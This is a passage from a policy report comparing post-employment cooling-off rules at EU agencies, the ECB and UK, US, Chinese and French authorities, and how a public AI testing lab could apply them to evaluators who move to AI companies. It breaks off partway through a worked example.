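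When the Commission assesses a job, it considers whether the person would work on files she used to handle, whether she would represent outside interests before the Commission, and whether the employer is public or private. It also considers whether the move could cast doubt on her past impartiality. A public AI lab could use this last factor to restrict a tester who joins a company shortly after writing a favourable report on its model, even if she took no secrets with her.

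The Commission can bar a former staff member for up to two years from matters related to their last three years of service. It can also impose what it calls a "cooling off period", for example by barring professional contact with former colleagues. In an EU decision, the phrase may therefore mean something much milder than a ban on taking a new job.

### How often EU agencies forbid a job

Fourteen of the 15 EU agencies that the European Ombudsman reviewed had adopted the Commission's rules for their own staff. Her team inspected 54 files from nine of the agencies, on cases from January 2023 to June 2025. Thirty-four of the files were notifications of jobs and other activities after leaving an agency, and the rest concerned board members and staff on unpaid leave.

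About half of the 34 notifications were for jobs in the private sector, and the next largest group was for jobs at other public bodies. The agencies rejected only one and approved the other 33, in several cases with restrictions. They barred some people from lobbying their former agency or contacting former colleagues on a company's behalf, and others from involvement in cases they had handled or in the agency's procurement procedures.

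These figures don't show that the agencies were lax, because staff who expect a refusal may never apply for the job. They also aren't a basis for predicting how often an AI lab would refuse. The Ombudsman inspected only a sample of files and asked the agencies for cases involving senior or managerial staff, so the figures are weak evidence about junior staff.

The one refusal involved a former employee who wanted to join a company that had a contract with the agency. The agency concluded that the move could cast doubt on its own decisions about that contract. The case was closer to the kind the UN's procurement rule addresses than to one involving AI evaluation.

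Another agency's decision is more useful to an AI lab. The agency barred someone from a new position for ten months from when they last had access to sensitive non-public information. The Ombudsman said the length of such a ban is a judgement call that should reflect the person's seniority, the nature of the information, the employer's interests and the tasks in the new job.

All of these factors except seniority work well for an AI evaluator. They all support a longer ban if a tester read company A's training data and will train models at company B, but no ban if she wrote questions for a public benchmark and will work on B's customer support. However, the lab needs reliable records of the last access, because a single visit to a forgotten shared folder could restart the cooling-off period.

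The European Banking Authority (EBA) has guidance on which job moves are likely to cause problems. According to the European Ombudsman, the guidance identifies moves to employers that are subject to the EBA's decisions or affected by them. The EBA considers the risk particularly high if the person had either a senior role or access to non-public information, the new role is senior, and the new employer has a strong interest in the agency's work. A lab could adopt most of these criteria but should drop the condition that the new role is senior, because a researcher can use secret information in an ordinary research post.

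### Contact bans

The European Medicines Agency sometimes imposes a contact ban, which it also calls a "distance clause". For a set period, the former employee may not have direct, individual contact with anyone at the agency about work. This is broader than a lobbying ban, which would stop her only from promoting her new employer's interests, because it also covers seemingly neutral questions, such as how an assessment is going.

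This ban would close a gap in the British rules, under which a former official may get permission to keep dealing with government on a new employer's normal business. A tester who had moved to company B could not call a former colleague to ask when the next round of tests begins. But the Ombudsman describes the ban as concerning individual contact, so it might still allow B to bring her to a formal meeting with several of the lab's staff. A lab that wants to rule out such meetings should say so in the decision.

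During a pre-release test, a company's engineers and the lab's testers may need to talk every day. A contact ban would require B to give that work to someone else, which is a small burden for a large company. Like a lobbying ban, a contact ban protects the lab's independence but not A's secrets.

### Case lists and a ban that lasted almost three years

The European Commission's competition department, which investigates cartels, mergers and state subsidies, gives departing staff a list of cases they may not work on, as the European Chemicals Agency does. The list covers their entire service in the department, not just the last three years.

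The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns*, from November 2025, describes a permanent restriction on a manager who had spent more than 20 years in a Commission department. In July 2021 the manager declared a possible conflict of interest involving a global law firm, and the department took the manager off cases that concerned the firm or its clients. The manager notified the Commission of the new job in August. The Commission approved it on 1 October, on condition that the manager never work on past cases or others directly related to them.

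The first case list came with that approval, but the manager kept working on cases until leaving on 14 January 2022. The department sent an updated list on 17 February, according to the European Ombudsman's *Inspection report on how the European Commission responded to concerns*. An AI lab would also have to update its list if a researcher ran more evaluations after the lab had approved her move.

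In 2024 the manager left the law firm for a large multinational company. The two-year notification period had ended, so Article 16 no longer required the manager to report the move. But in November the manager asked the Commission about working on a competition case that was not on the list. The Commission replied in December, almost three years after the manager had left its staff, that even indirect involvement would create a risk of a conflict of interest.

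The Commission could still impose this restriction because another part of Article 16, which has no time limit, requires former staff to behave with integrity and discretion when accepting appointments. The Commission regards the list as a reminder of the cases it has identified, and the ban also covers related cases that are not listed. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration and called the Commission's approach robust. However, the Commission made this decision only because the manager asked, and someone less careful might have started work without asking.

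An AI lab could list the evaluations a researcher worked on, but defining "related" would be harder. A competition case has named parties and a decision that someone can appeal. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months, and a new version may share most of its training and some of its weaknesses with the old one. The lab could treat a new model as related if the lab's unpublished findings about the old one still apply. It would then have to answer questions from former staff for years, as the Commission did.

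A case list is most useful when a tester joins a company whose model she assessed, because it can keep her out of the company's dealings with the lab over that model. If she joins another company, the list is as weak as any other ban limited to specific matters, since that company's models may not be on it.

### The European Central Bank's rules for supervisors

Bank supervisors are in a position closer to that of AI evaluators. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, so its staff see confidential information about competing companies, any of which might later hire them. The ECB's *Staff Rules* (2026) set fixed cooling-off periods for people who spent at least six months in supervision:

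| Rank | Bank they directly supervised | Direct competitor of that bank | How long they must report new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | One year, or up to two in exceptional cases | Six months | Two years |
| Middle-ranking staff | Six months | Three months | Six months |

All these periods start when the person's involvement in supervision ends, which may be well before the last day at work. A middle-ranking supervisor who stops overseeing a bank in March and leaves the ECB in June may join that bank in September, only three months after leaving. She must also notify the ECB before she accepts a job, whereas the Commission requires notice only before the job starts.

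For anyone employed for up to four years, neither the ban nor the reporting duty may last longer than half the period of employment. A manager who stayed one year could therefore face a ban of at most six months. The ECB's *Conditions of Short-Term Employment for Staff of the European Central Bank* (2026) also provide for a cooling-off period, so staff on short contracts can still face restrictions.

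The cap addresses the complaint that a one-year job could lead to a one-year ban. Its weakness for an AI lab is that sensitive knowledge does not grow steadily with time served. A researcher can read three companies' internal data in her first month. The six-month minimum in supervision would cause a similar problem at a lab, because it would exempt an expert on loan for three months.

The ECB imposes a longer ban on joining the bank a person supervised than on joining its competitors. This makes sense if the main worry is that supervisors will be lenient with a bank that might hire them. It is less suited to protecting trade secrets, because a tester who knows how company A trains its models can tell A nothing new about that but could help its competitor B a great deal. Under the ECB's periods, a middle-ranking tester who had worked only on A's models would wait six months to join A and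 three to join B. A lab concerned mainly with leaks would want the longer wait to apply to B.

The ECB has separate rules for other staff. Managers in areas such as economics and research must wait three months before joining any financial company established in the EU, even one they never dealt with. Managers who helped to select a supplier or manage its contract may not work for that supplier for six months if the contract is worth more than €200,000, or for a year if it is worth €1 million or more.

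The European Central Bank pays an allowance to people under a cooling-off period only if the ban leaves them unemployed and without a suitable alternative job. Someone who took a poorly paid university post while waiting would apparently receive nothing. The European Ombudsman's 2022 *Decision on how the European Central Bank deals with ‘revolving door’ cases* gave the allowance as 80% of the last basic salary in the first year and 60% in the next. The Commission's 2018 decision on Article 16 provides no allowance for people whom it prevents from taking a job.

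In practice, the ECB rarely used its mandatory bans. The European Ombudsman reviewed 26 cases from 2020 and 2021, four of which involved staff on unpaid leave. All but one of the 26 involved a move to the private sector. In each year, only one person had to observe a mandatory cooling-off period after leaving, and it lasted three months. The ECB relied more on measures it could take before staff left, such as removing their access to sensitive information or giving them less critical work.

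Rules that cover only fixed categories of staff can also miss someone. In February 2022 an ECB economist joined a private bank while on unpaid leave. No cooling-off period applied, because he was not a manager and had not worked in supervision. The ECB had cut his access to monetary policy information more than three months earlier. But within a week of starting, he co-wrote a note for the bank's clients about the latest meeting of the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates. He resigned from the ECB in March, after the ECB asked the bank what his job really involved.

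As the Ombudsman understood it, the ECB could not impose a cooling-off period on staff outside the listed categories once they had left. Article 16 lets EU institutions impose one on any former employee whose new job meets its conditions. An advantage of the ECB's approach is that people can work out before they join how long they might have to wait. Under Article 16, they may not know until they have found a new job and applied for permission, which could put off researchers with offers from companies.

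The Ombudsman suggested that the ECB extend its lobbying ban for senior staff from six months to a year. The ECB rules in force since April 2026 still set it at six months. According to its *Ethics* page, the ECB can also check former staff's private financial transactions for a time after they leave. An AI lab might want a similar power over departing staff who know when a listed company will release its next model.

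The table below shows how each rule would apply to an AI evaluator who took no part in procurement.

| Rule | Trigger | Length | Fit to an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN employer ban | Personal part in procurement with the vendor in the last three years | One year | None |
| UN ban on representing others | Responsibility for the procurement matter in the last three years | Two years | None |
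| UNICEF employer ban | Procurement work, then a job with a supplier | Two years | None |
| IAEA employer ban | A job with a vendor in the same technical area | Two years | Poor: restricts nobody or nearly everybody, depending on what the lab buys |
| Article 16 notification duty | Almost any new job outside the EU institutions | Two years | Good: covers contract staff, but not every outside expert |
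| Article 16 power to forbid or restrict | A job related to the last three years' work that could conflict with the institution's interests | Usually six months to two years | Good, but hard to predict, and a missed deadline means approval |
| Article 16 lobbying ban | Senior rank | 12 months | Poor: misses most testers unless the lab extends it |
| Ban counted from last access | Access to sensitive non-public information | Ten months in the known case | Very good, if the lab keeps reliable access records |
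| European Medicines Agency contact ban | A decision in the individual case | Set case by case | Partial: limits influence on the lab but not the use of secrets |
| Competition department case list | Responsibility for a case, or a directly related one | No end date | Partial: useful if she joins the company she tested, much less so at a rival |
| ECB ban on joining a supervised bank | Direct supervision of the bank | Six months or one year, up to two years in exceptional cases | Good against favouritism |
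| ECB ban on joining a direct competitor | Direct supervision of the bank's rival | Three or six months | Good against leaks, but shorter than the ban on the supervised bank |

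## Cooling-off rules in national agencies and recent moves to AI companies

National governments use two kinds of rules to restrict former officials. Influence rules limit whom they may contact on behalf of a new employer, while knowledge rules limit where they may work, or on what, because of the secrets they have learned. If a tester moves from a public lab to company B, an influence rule stops her from contacting former colleagues about B's next evaluation, but only a knowledge rule addresses the risk that she will use company A's secrets, which she learned at the lab, in her new job.

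Britain and the United States restrict how most officials can use their influence after leaving government, but apply their strictest rules on the use of sensitive knowledge only to small groups such as intelligence staff. Neither country designed these rules for people who test AI models.

### The British rules since October 2025

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) vetted the moves of ministers and the most senior officials until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and senior officials to the Civil Service Commission, according to ACOBA's closing notice.

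The reform changed little for ordinary staff, because departments still decide their cases. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science department, DSIT, as Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* confirms. DSIT therefore decides on all but the most senior AISI leavers. The Cabinet Office rules divide the work by grade:

| Grade | Who decides | Which jobs need approval | What the public sees |
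|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general (SCS3) | The Prime Minister, on the Commission's advice | Any new job within two years | Usually the Commission's advice |
| Directors (SCS2) and deputy directors (SCS1) | The department | Jobs within two years that match a trigger | A summary of the decision |
| Everyone below | The department | Jobs within one year, exceptionally two, that match a trigger | Nothing about the individual case |

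The seven triggers include official dealings with the new employer in the last two years of service, responsibility for decisions that affected it, and a new job that involves lobbying the government. The trigger most relevant to an AI tester is access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. It has no time limit, so a tester who saw one company's commercially sensitive information three years before leaving would still have to apply before joining a competitor.

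The department can approve the job with or without conditions. It can impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban, or require the person to stand aside from parts of the new employer's business. No condition may last more than two years from the last day of paid service. The department must tell the new employer about the conditions. Applicants should not accept a job until they have approval.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) could keep a tester who knows one AI company's secrets away from the work at another where those secrets would be most useful. British rules give departments enough power to protect such knowledge, but the conditions departments usually impose mostly address former officials' influence.

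The Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026) shows the usual conditions for a senior official. Michael Potter, formerly the government's chief digital officer, may not disclose or use privileged information. For two years after leaving, he also may not lobby the government for UKAI, advise it on government contracts, start contact with government on its behalf, or advise on policies he had helped to shape. Only the condition on privileged information would protect a private company's secrets.

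Potter's letter gives no end date for that condition, although the rules limit all conditions to two years. A former official could argue that it expires with the others, which is another reason for a lab to write its own confidentiality clause.

Permanent secretaries must normally wait at least three months before starting an outside job, but lower grades have no standard waiting period. If the Civil Service Commission strongly objects to a senior official's move, it can advise that the job is unsuitable, but the Prime Minister decides. Departments have no outside adviser on junior cases. In October 2025 the Commission (2025) promised more information about audits of how departments apply the rules, which may show whether departments treat similar cases alike.

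### American limits on contact with the government

The main American law, 18 U.S.C. 207, makes certain contacts with the government a crime. It does not require former officials to get approval for a new job. The text in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* contains several bans that affect executive branch staff:

| Who | What the law forbids | For how long |
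|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter | Trying to influence the government on that matter for someone else | Permanently |
| Anyone who had official responsibility for a matter in their last year | The same | Two years |
| Senior staff, defined mainly by pay | Trying to influence their old department for someone else on any matter | One year |
| The most senior officials | The same, and also contacting top officials elsewhere in the executive branch | Two years |
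| Anyone who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation in their last year | Using protected information to help or advise someone else on that negotiation | One year |

The permanent ban covers only a "particular matter" that involved specific parties while the person worked on it. It must also be the same matter when the person makes contact, according to NRC's *Key Elements for 18 U.S.C. § 207(a)(1) and (a)(2) Restrictions* (2021), a one-page table for staff of the American nuclear regulator.

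A tester at CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, might evaluate company B's model and then join B. The agreement to test that model would probably count as a particular matter because it names a company, so she could never try to persuade CAISI to change its conclusions from that evaluation. Her work on a general guide to testing would not count, and B's next model might be a new matter.

Like the UN's two-year contact ban, the law lets her help behind the scenes, for example by drafting B's objections to the evaluation for a colleague to send.

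The rule on trade and treaty negotiations is an exception because it covers advice as well as contact. It applies if the person had access to information that the department had marked as exempt from public release, and knew or should have known that it was marked. For a year after leaving, the person may not use that information to represent, aid or advise anyone else on the negotiation. The same rule for AI evaluators would forbid a tester from using marked information about A's training methods to advise B, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that the tester had used it in giving the advice.

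The Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year ban for some categories of senior post if it finds that the ban would make it unduly hard to recruit qualified staff and that a waiver would not create the potential for undue influence or unfair advantage. The waiver applies to the post, so candidates can learn about it before they accept the job.

### The ban on senior bank examiners

Under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), a senior American bank examiner may not take paid work with a bank they examined, or with a company that controls it, for one year after leaving their agency. The ban covers work as an employee, director or consultant.

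Congress created the one-year post-employment restriction for senior bank examiners in 2004, after a Senate investigation into Riggs Bank. The government's lead examiner at Riggs had advised against formal action over the bank's weak money-laundering controls, and then took a job there. Four banking agencies adopted joint rules the next year, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

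The Federal Reserve's version, in eCFR's *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners*, applies to very few people. It covers only examiners who had "continuing, broad and lead responsibility" for a bank, dealt routinely with its staff, and devoted a substantial part of their work to it. They must also have held this role for at least two of their last 12 months of employment. An examiner who moves to other work 11 months before leaving can join the bank at once.

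The agency's head can waive the ban by certifying that a waiver would not affect the integrity of supervision. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's rule, in eCFR's *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners*, contains the same test. Violators face a penalty of up to $250,000, removal from the bank, or both. A removal order can also bar them from all insured banks for up to five years.

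Unlike the European Central Bank's rules, the ban does not cover the examined bank's competitors, which can hire the examiner immediately. It therefore does little to protect the bank's secrets, but it does prevent the bank from hiring, for a year, someone who knows what the regulator thinks of it and how the next examination will work.

The same rule at a public AI lab would bar the person who led the evaluation of company A's model from working for A for a year. This would deter them from writing a lenient report in the hope of a job there. But they could take A's secrets to company B the day after leaving, and an ordinary tester could join either company. To protect those secrets as well, the lab would have to extend the ban to A's competitors and to everyone who had seen the sensitive data.

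### The ban on foreign work for intelligence staff

A stricter American rule covers people who held sensitive intelligence posts. Under 50 U.S.C. 3073a, for 30 months after leaving, they may not work for a foreign government on national security, intelligence, military or internal security matters. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. It also covers giving advice, and working for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. Congress introduced these bans in 2022, the year after three former American intelligence and military personnel admitted to hacking for a company in the United Arab Emirates.

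The head of each agency decides which posts the rule covers, based on the holder's access to intelligence sources, methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters, regardless of seniority. The text in the U.S. Code includes contractors and people on loan, and the 30 months start when someone leaves the sensitive post, even if they stay at the agency.

The agency must give staff written notice when it decides that they may become subject to the restriction and again when they take up a covered post. Its regulations must also explain how staff can opt out of covered posts. As a condition of employment, staff in these posts sign an agreement to report any relevant foreign job when they accept it and at least once a year afterwards. The law sets no end date for this reporting.

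A former employee can ask the agency in writing for a waiver, which it may grant for up to five years if the work would not harm national security. Time under a waiver does not count toward the 30-month ban. Otherwise, someone could take a harmless job under a waiver until the ban expired, then move to a job the agency would have refused. An AI lab should copy this rule if it lets former testers join rivals for work such as customer support.

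The rule does not cover CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency, and a move to an American AI company would not count as foreign government work. A lab could still use the rule's structure by designating posts whose holders see several companies' confidential data and telling candidates which employers the restriction covers. Current staff could choose less sensitive work to avoid the restriction. The restriction would need to be much shorter than the one for intelligence staff, because intelligence sources can stay in danger for decades, while most training methods become outdated within months or a few years.

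### China's waiting period for people who held state secrets

Article 46 of China's state secrets law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), in force since May 2024, imposes a waiting period on people who leave posts that involve state secrets. During this period, they may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. They must still keep the secrets after the period ends.

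The procedure is in Article 53 of the State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), regulations that took effect in September 2024. Before leaving, the person attends a reminder interview and signs a pledge. The employer takes back documents and equipment, closes access to classified systems and sets the length of the waiting period. The person may not disclose the secrets, use them for gain or use them to provide services to any organization or individual.

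Neither text sets a minimum or maximum length for the wait. The law classifies people as core, important or general according to how deeply their work involves secrets, but it does not set a number of months for each category. An employer can therefore match the wait to what a person knows, but candidates, unlike those subject to the European Central Bank's fixed periods, cannot tell from these texts how long they might have to wait.

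China's state secrets law covers information whose disclosure could harm national security and interests. This can include scientific and technological information, but a private company's training method is not automatically covered. A Chinese evaluator who had seen only ordinary commercial secrets might therefore face no waiting period under this law.

Article 36 requires public bodies to protect data that become a state secret only when combined. Comparisons between AI companies raise a similar problem. A lab could classify a comparison as more sensitive than the separate facts behind it and base the cooling-off period on that classification.

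Travel controls are harder to justify for a public AI lab. They can stop a former employee from seeing family or attending a conference, but they would not stop her from joining a domestic competitor. China's rules do require employers to provide benefits or compensation when secrecy duties limit someone's lawful rights.

### France's three-year rule and Cédric O

In France, Article 432-13 of the Penal Code makes it a crime for ministers and officials to work for, advise or invest in certain companies within three years of leaving the relevant post. The ban applies if they supervised the company, made contracts with it, recommended decisions about it, or gave formal opinions on such contracts or decisions. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000, which can be higher if the person profited.

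This rule might cover a French tester whose report helped a regulator decide whether to allow a model, but not one who ran voluntary tests with no official decision attached. It would apply to the company she tested but not to its competitors, so it has the same weakness as the American examiner ban.

France's ethics authority, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), reviews the job moves of former ministers and some officials. In 2025 it issued 641 opinions on such moves, more than 60% of them to the private sector, according to HATVP (2026). It approved 76.7% with conditions and found 3% incompatible with the person's public role. Its reviews of people leaving public office took 46.8 days on average, against a legal limit of two months.

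For most civil servants, the employing body decides whether to approve a move. A review by HATVP (2026) found that follow-up on the conditions attached to approvals could be improved. A high rate of conditional approval offers limited protection if nobody checks compliance.

A new company can fall outside cooling-off rules, as in the case of Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In sworn testimony published by the Assemblée nationale, he said that he had handled digital policy in government, co-founded Mistral AI and later started another AI company. As a former minister, he needed an opinion from France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life on private work until May 2025.

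In 2022 the authority opposed his plan to join the board of Atos, an established IT company that worked with the French state. Mistral, by contrast, was founded in April 2023, 11 months after he left office. He could not have supervised it or signed a contract with it as a minister, so there were no past dealings to trigger the three-year criminal ban. Yet his contacts and knowledge of French digital policy could be valuable to a new AI company.

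If a public AI lab's employer ban listed only the companies whose models it had tested, a departing researcher could found a start-up and use what she had learned from all of them to build its first model. The ban should also cover any company that trains competing models, including one she founds.

### British officials who joined AI companies

Britain publishes enough about individual moves to show what restrictions officials received. James Lowe, Head of AI Engineering, left government on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT barred him from disclosing or using privileged information. While he was still in government, it also barred him from commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic. It listed no waiting period or lobbying ban.

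Daisy McGregor, Deputy Director for AI International Policy, left DSIT on 28 February 2025 and joined Anthropic's policy division on 18 March. The department took her off live policy discussions immediately. It told her not to engage with the government for three months and limited her lobbying for a year. The lobbying limit covered policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, and funding and contracts that would give it an unfair advantage.

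The records do not indicate that Lowe or McGregor had seen unreleased models. Their cases show how the department handles moves to an AI company but are not evidence that either took a company's secrets to a rival.

McGregor's conditions included an exception that let her work on every aspect of a memorandum of understanding that Anthropic and the government had signed two weeks before she left. According to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the memorandum includes cooperation with AISI on evaluating AI capabilities and security risks. If DSIT gave a former AISI tester the same exception, the tester could soon be working with their old team on behalf of a company that team tests.

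DSIT's decisions are hard to reconcile. Imran Shafi, the director responsible for AI policy, received a one-year lobbying ban when he left in June 2025 for the AI infrastructure company Nscale. Liam Wilkinson, Head of AI Incubation, received a ban of the same length when he joined the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, in April 2026. A communications director who went to the England and Wales Cricket Board also received a one-year ban, according to DSIT. Lowe, who went to a leading AI developer, received no lobbying ban.

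Perhaps Lowe's terms omitted an influence rule because his new job was technical and involved little contact with government, which would be a sensible reason. But if a tester who knew several companies' secrets left on the same terms, only the ban on disclosing or using privileged information would protect those companies.

Some of the published conditions are also carelessly written. In the entry for an official who joined Universities UK in 2025, the length of the lobbying ban is given as "6 months/one year", and a placeholder appears instead of the new employer's name. If the letter to the official contained the same text, it would be hard to tell when the ban ended.

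Rishi Sunak received much tighter conditions when he became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025, although he had left office 14 months earlier. As prime minister he had launched what is now AISI, but he had not met one-to-one with the company. ACOBA thought the delay and a change of government had made his information less valuable, but added that it was hard to show that everything he knew was obsolete.

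For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the government for Anthropic, start any contact with it on the company's behalf or advise on government contracts. ACOBA also limited his role to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and excluded matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the government and that it had internal procedures to ensure compliance.

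Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, faced a similar two-year lobbying ban when he joined Anthropic. His *Advice letter* also barred him from seeking business for the company by lobbying contacts in other governments and organizations whom he had met through his government job. An international AI lab might need such a condition, since its staff would make contacts in many countries.

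The closest British case to a rule based on what a person knows involves Gaven Smith, who ran technology at the intelligence agency GCHQ and then advised Faculty AI. He stepped aside in November 2023 but remained employed until January 2024. In its *Advice letter*, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) counted the gap from November, when his access to relevant information ended, and accepted just over eight months as sufficient. It also barred him for two years from advising Faculty on anything to do with Britain's security or intelligence agencies.

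| Person and new employer | Time between old and new work | Limits on contact with government | Limits on the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Lowe, Anthropic | One day | None listed | No use of privileged information |
| Daisy McGregor, Anthropic | 18 days | No engagement for three months, and limited lobbying for one year | No use of privileged information |
| Imran Shafi, Nscale | Start date not confirmed | No lobbying for one year | No use of privileged information |
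| Liam Booth-Smith, Anthropic | Over 11 months | No lobbying or engagement for two years | No use of privileged information, and none of his old policy areas |
| Rishi Sunak, Anthropic | 14 months | No lobbying and no starting contact for two years | No use of privileged information, and strategic advice only |
| Gaven Smith, Faculty AI | Over eight months since last access | No lobbying or direct engagement for two years | No use of privileged information, and no advice on intelligence agencies |

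The restrictions were stricter for more senior people. This makes sense for limiting influence, because ministers are more likely to take a call from a former prime minister than from an engineer, but less sense for protecting technical secrets, since access to them does not depend on rank. Several of the time limits have expired, including those on Sunak and Booth-Smith, which ended in July 2026 and left only their duties of confidentiality and the separate lobbying rules for members of Parliament.

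These decisions offer no precedent for the case that most concerns an AI lab, in which someone who has examined one company's confidential model wants to join another. ACOBA identified no specific information held by Sunak or Booth-Smith that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage, and Smith said he had no sensitive information about Faculty's competitors.

### What the records leave out

None of the job titles in DSIT's published decisions for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 identifies anyone as AISI staff. People may still have moved from AISI to companies without appearing there, because the DSIT collection covers only directors, deputy directors and staff of equivalent rank, including special advisers. The Civil Service Commission publishes its advice on higher grades. Neither source covers staff below deputy director, who probably include most of the researchers who run AISI's tests.

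Those researchers still have to apply if a trigger fits. DSIT may have imposed long waits on some of them, or it may have approved every move without conditions. Outsiders cannot tell how many testers joined companies they had tested, how many knew a competitor's secrets, or how many never applied. They also cannot tell whether DSIT has ever restricted a tester's work at a rival under the trigger for competitors' information.

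The United States publishes even less of this information, because 18 U.S.C. 207 does not require approval for a new job, so there is no decision to publish. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. The law could limit her contacts with the government, but there is no entry like McGregor's setting out what she could and could not do at the company.

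Campaign groups do much of the work of tracking such moves. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), from the American watchdog Revolving Door Project, covers one administration. In France, the Observatoire des multinationales used a political newsletter and the ethics authority's published opinions to build a sample of 528 people who had moved between the public and private sectors. The newsletter and the opinions both over-represent prominent people, so a similar method would miss most AI evaluators.

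Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires the Commission to assess new jobs taken by former staff, including those from its AI Office. The Commission must publish cases each year, but only those about lobbying by former senior officials. An evaluator on a one-year contract could therefore join an AI company without the case being published, whether the Commission imposed strict conditions or none.

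A public lab can fill much of this gap without naming anyone. Each year it could publish how many researchers left, how many joined AI companies, and how many of those had seen confidential information about a competitor of their new employer. It could also report how often it imposed a waiting period or limited a departing researcher's new work, and how long each restriction lasted. A small lab may have to combine several years so that readers cannot identify individuals. AI companies could then judge whether the lab protects their secrets, and job applicants could see what restrictions they are likely to face when they leave.

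## Setting the scope, length and pay of a cooling-off period

The rules that governments and international organizations use only partly fit a tester who takes one company's secrets to its rival. A lab that wants a cooling-off period for such moves has to decide whom to cover, what to bar, when the period starts and whether to pay people while they wait. These choices affect one another, since a lab that covers few people can afford to pay them and can justify a longer wait, while a ban that covers everyone will have to be short.

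### Whom to cover

A rule based on grade is easy to administer. Applicants can tell from a job advert whether it covers them, and the lab does not have to show anyone its records of who had access to what. Grade also works well for lobbying bans, since senior staff usually have more contacts and more influence over them. In a 2019 decision on the European Commission, the European Ombudsman called for closer scrutiny of moves by senior officials for much the same reason.

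However, junior staff can know more secrets than their seniors. A rule based on the access log would cover a junior tester who had read two companies' internal data, but not a deputy director who had never seen an unreleased model.

The drawback of a fixed cutoff is that staff can arrange to stay just outside it. American federal employees appear to do this with their pay. The one-year contact ban for senior officials starts at a set salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that salaries bunch just below it. In agencies with broad regulatory powers, about a third of regulators seemed to hold their pay down, giving up roughly 5% of what they could have earned. The British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) warns of similar cliff edges if the law allowed non-competes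 only above a certain salary.

A tester who hopes to join a company next year might turn down the project with the most revealing data to avoid a ban, and that project is where the lab most needs good people. The lab can make the ban less of a deterrent by tying its length to the kind of access. Using a model through an ordinary chat window might carry no ban, seeing an unreleased model's results might carry three months, and reading several companies' internal research data might carry ten. The lab should set these lengths for whole projects, not single files, because otherwise someone could lose a job offer after a colleague shared the wrong folder. It should also tell people the length before they join a project.

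### What to bar

A lobbying ban burdens a researcher less than other restrictions do, and the lab could reasonably apply it to everyone who leaves to join a company whose models the lab tests. But a researcher under the ban can still privately advise the company on whom to approach at the lab. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission normally does not restrict such advice.

A matter ban lets the researcher take the job and keeps a good tester in the field. Its protection depends on how broadly the lab defines the matter. The Commission mostly limits the matter to particular files and cases. The Ombudsman gave the example of a competition official who had worked on the technology sector. The official could not work on the old cases but could immediately join a law firm with clients in that sector.

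When a senior official joined a global public affairs firm, the European Commission barred them from all work directly linked to the Brexit negotiations for two years. An AI lab should also define its restriction by subject, because a rival's model will have a different name but may benefit from the same secret.

A ban on joining certain employers is the bluntest option and the easiest to check, since people usually make their employer public but not their daily tasks. It also covers knowledge that a researcher would use without meaning to. But it can rule out jobs in which what she knows would be useless, so the lab should name only companies that could exploit that knowledge. For someone who has read company A's training data, those are A's competitors, including any she founds. The list need not include universities or chip makers. It should include A only if the lab is worried that researchers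 will write lenient reports about A in the hope of being hired there.

A lab needs to bar a researcher from joining a particular employer only when barring her from working on particular matters would leave her with very little of her new job to do.

### How long, and from what date

Non-competes at British companies typically last about six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade. The department expects courts to accept non-competes longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

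Google DeepMind's publishing rules offer a comparison for the length of a ban. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind evidently thought the delay was worth annoying its researchers. The ideas may still have been useful to rivals after six months, and the company also tightened its internal review. Still, a lab that wants a ban of a year or more should be able to explain why a tester's memory of a result needs longer protection than the developer gives its own papers.

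The start date of a cooling-off period can matter as much as its length. The last day at work is simple to use, and a new employer can check it. That date is right for a lobbying ban, because the researcher keeps meeting her colleagues until she leaves. For a restriction meant to protect secrets, the date of last access is better, and it gives both the researcher and the lab a reason to end her access early.

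If a cooling-off period runs from the date a researcher last had access to sensitive work, a manager who doesn't want to lose her could lengthen her ban by keeping her on a sensitive project until her last week. The lab should let staff ask to come off such projects as soon as they decide to leave, and set a deadline for releasing them. A stray log-in could also restart the period. To prevent arguments, the lab should give the researcher a signed statement of the date her access ended, and after that restart the period only if she opens something that contains new confidential information.

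### A worked case

Suppose a researcher last saw company A's unreleased model on 1 March. She works on published models through the spring, leaves the lab on 1 June and wants to join A's rival, company B.

| Rule | When she can work at B | Wait after leaving | Time since she last saw A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year employer ban from the last day | 1 June the next year | 12 months | 15 months |
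| Ten-month employer ban from the last day | 1 April | 10 months | 13 months |
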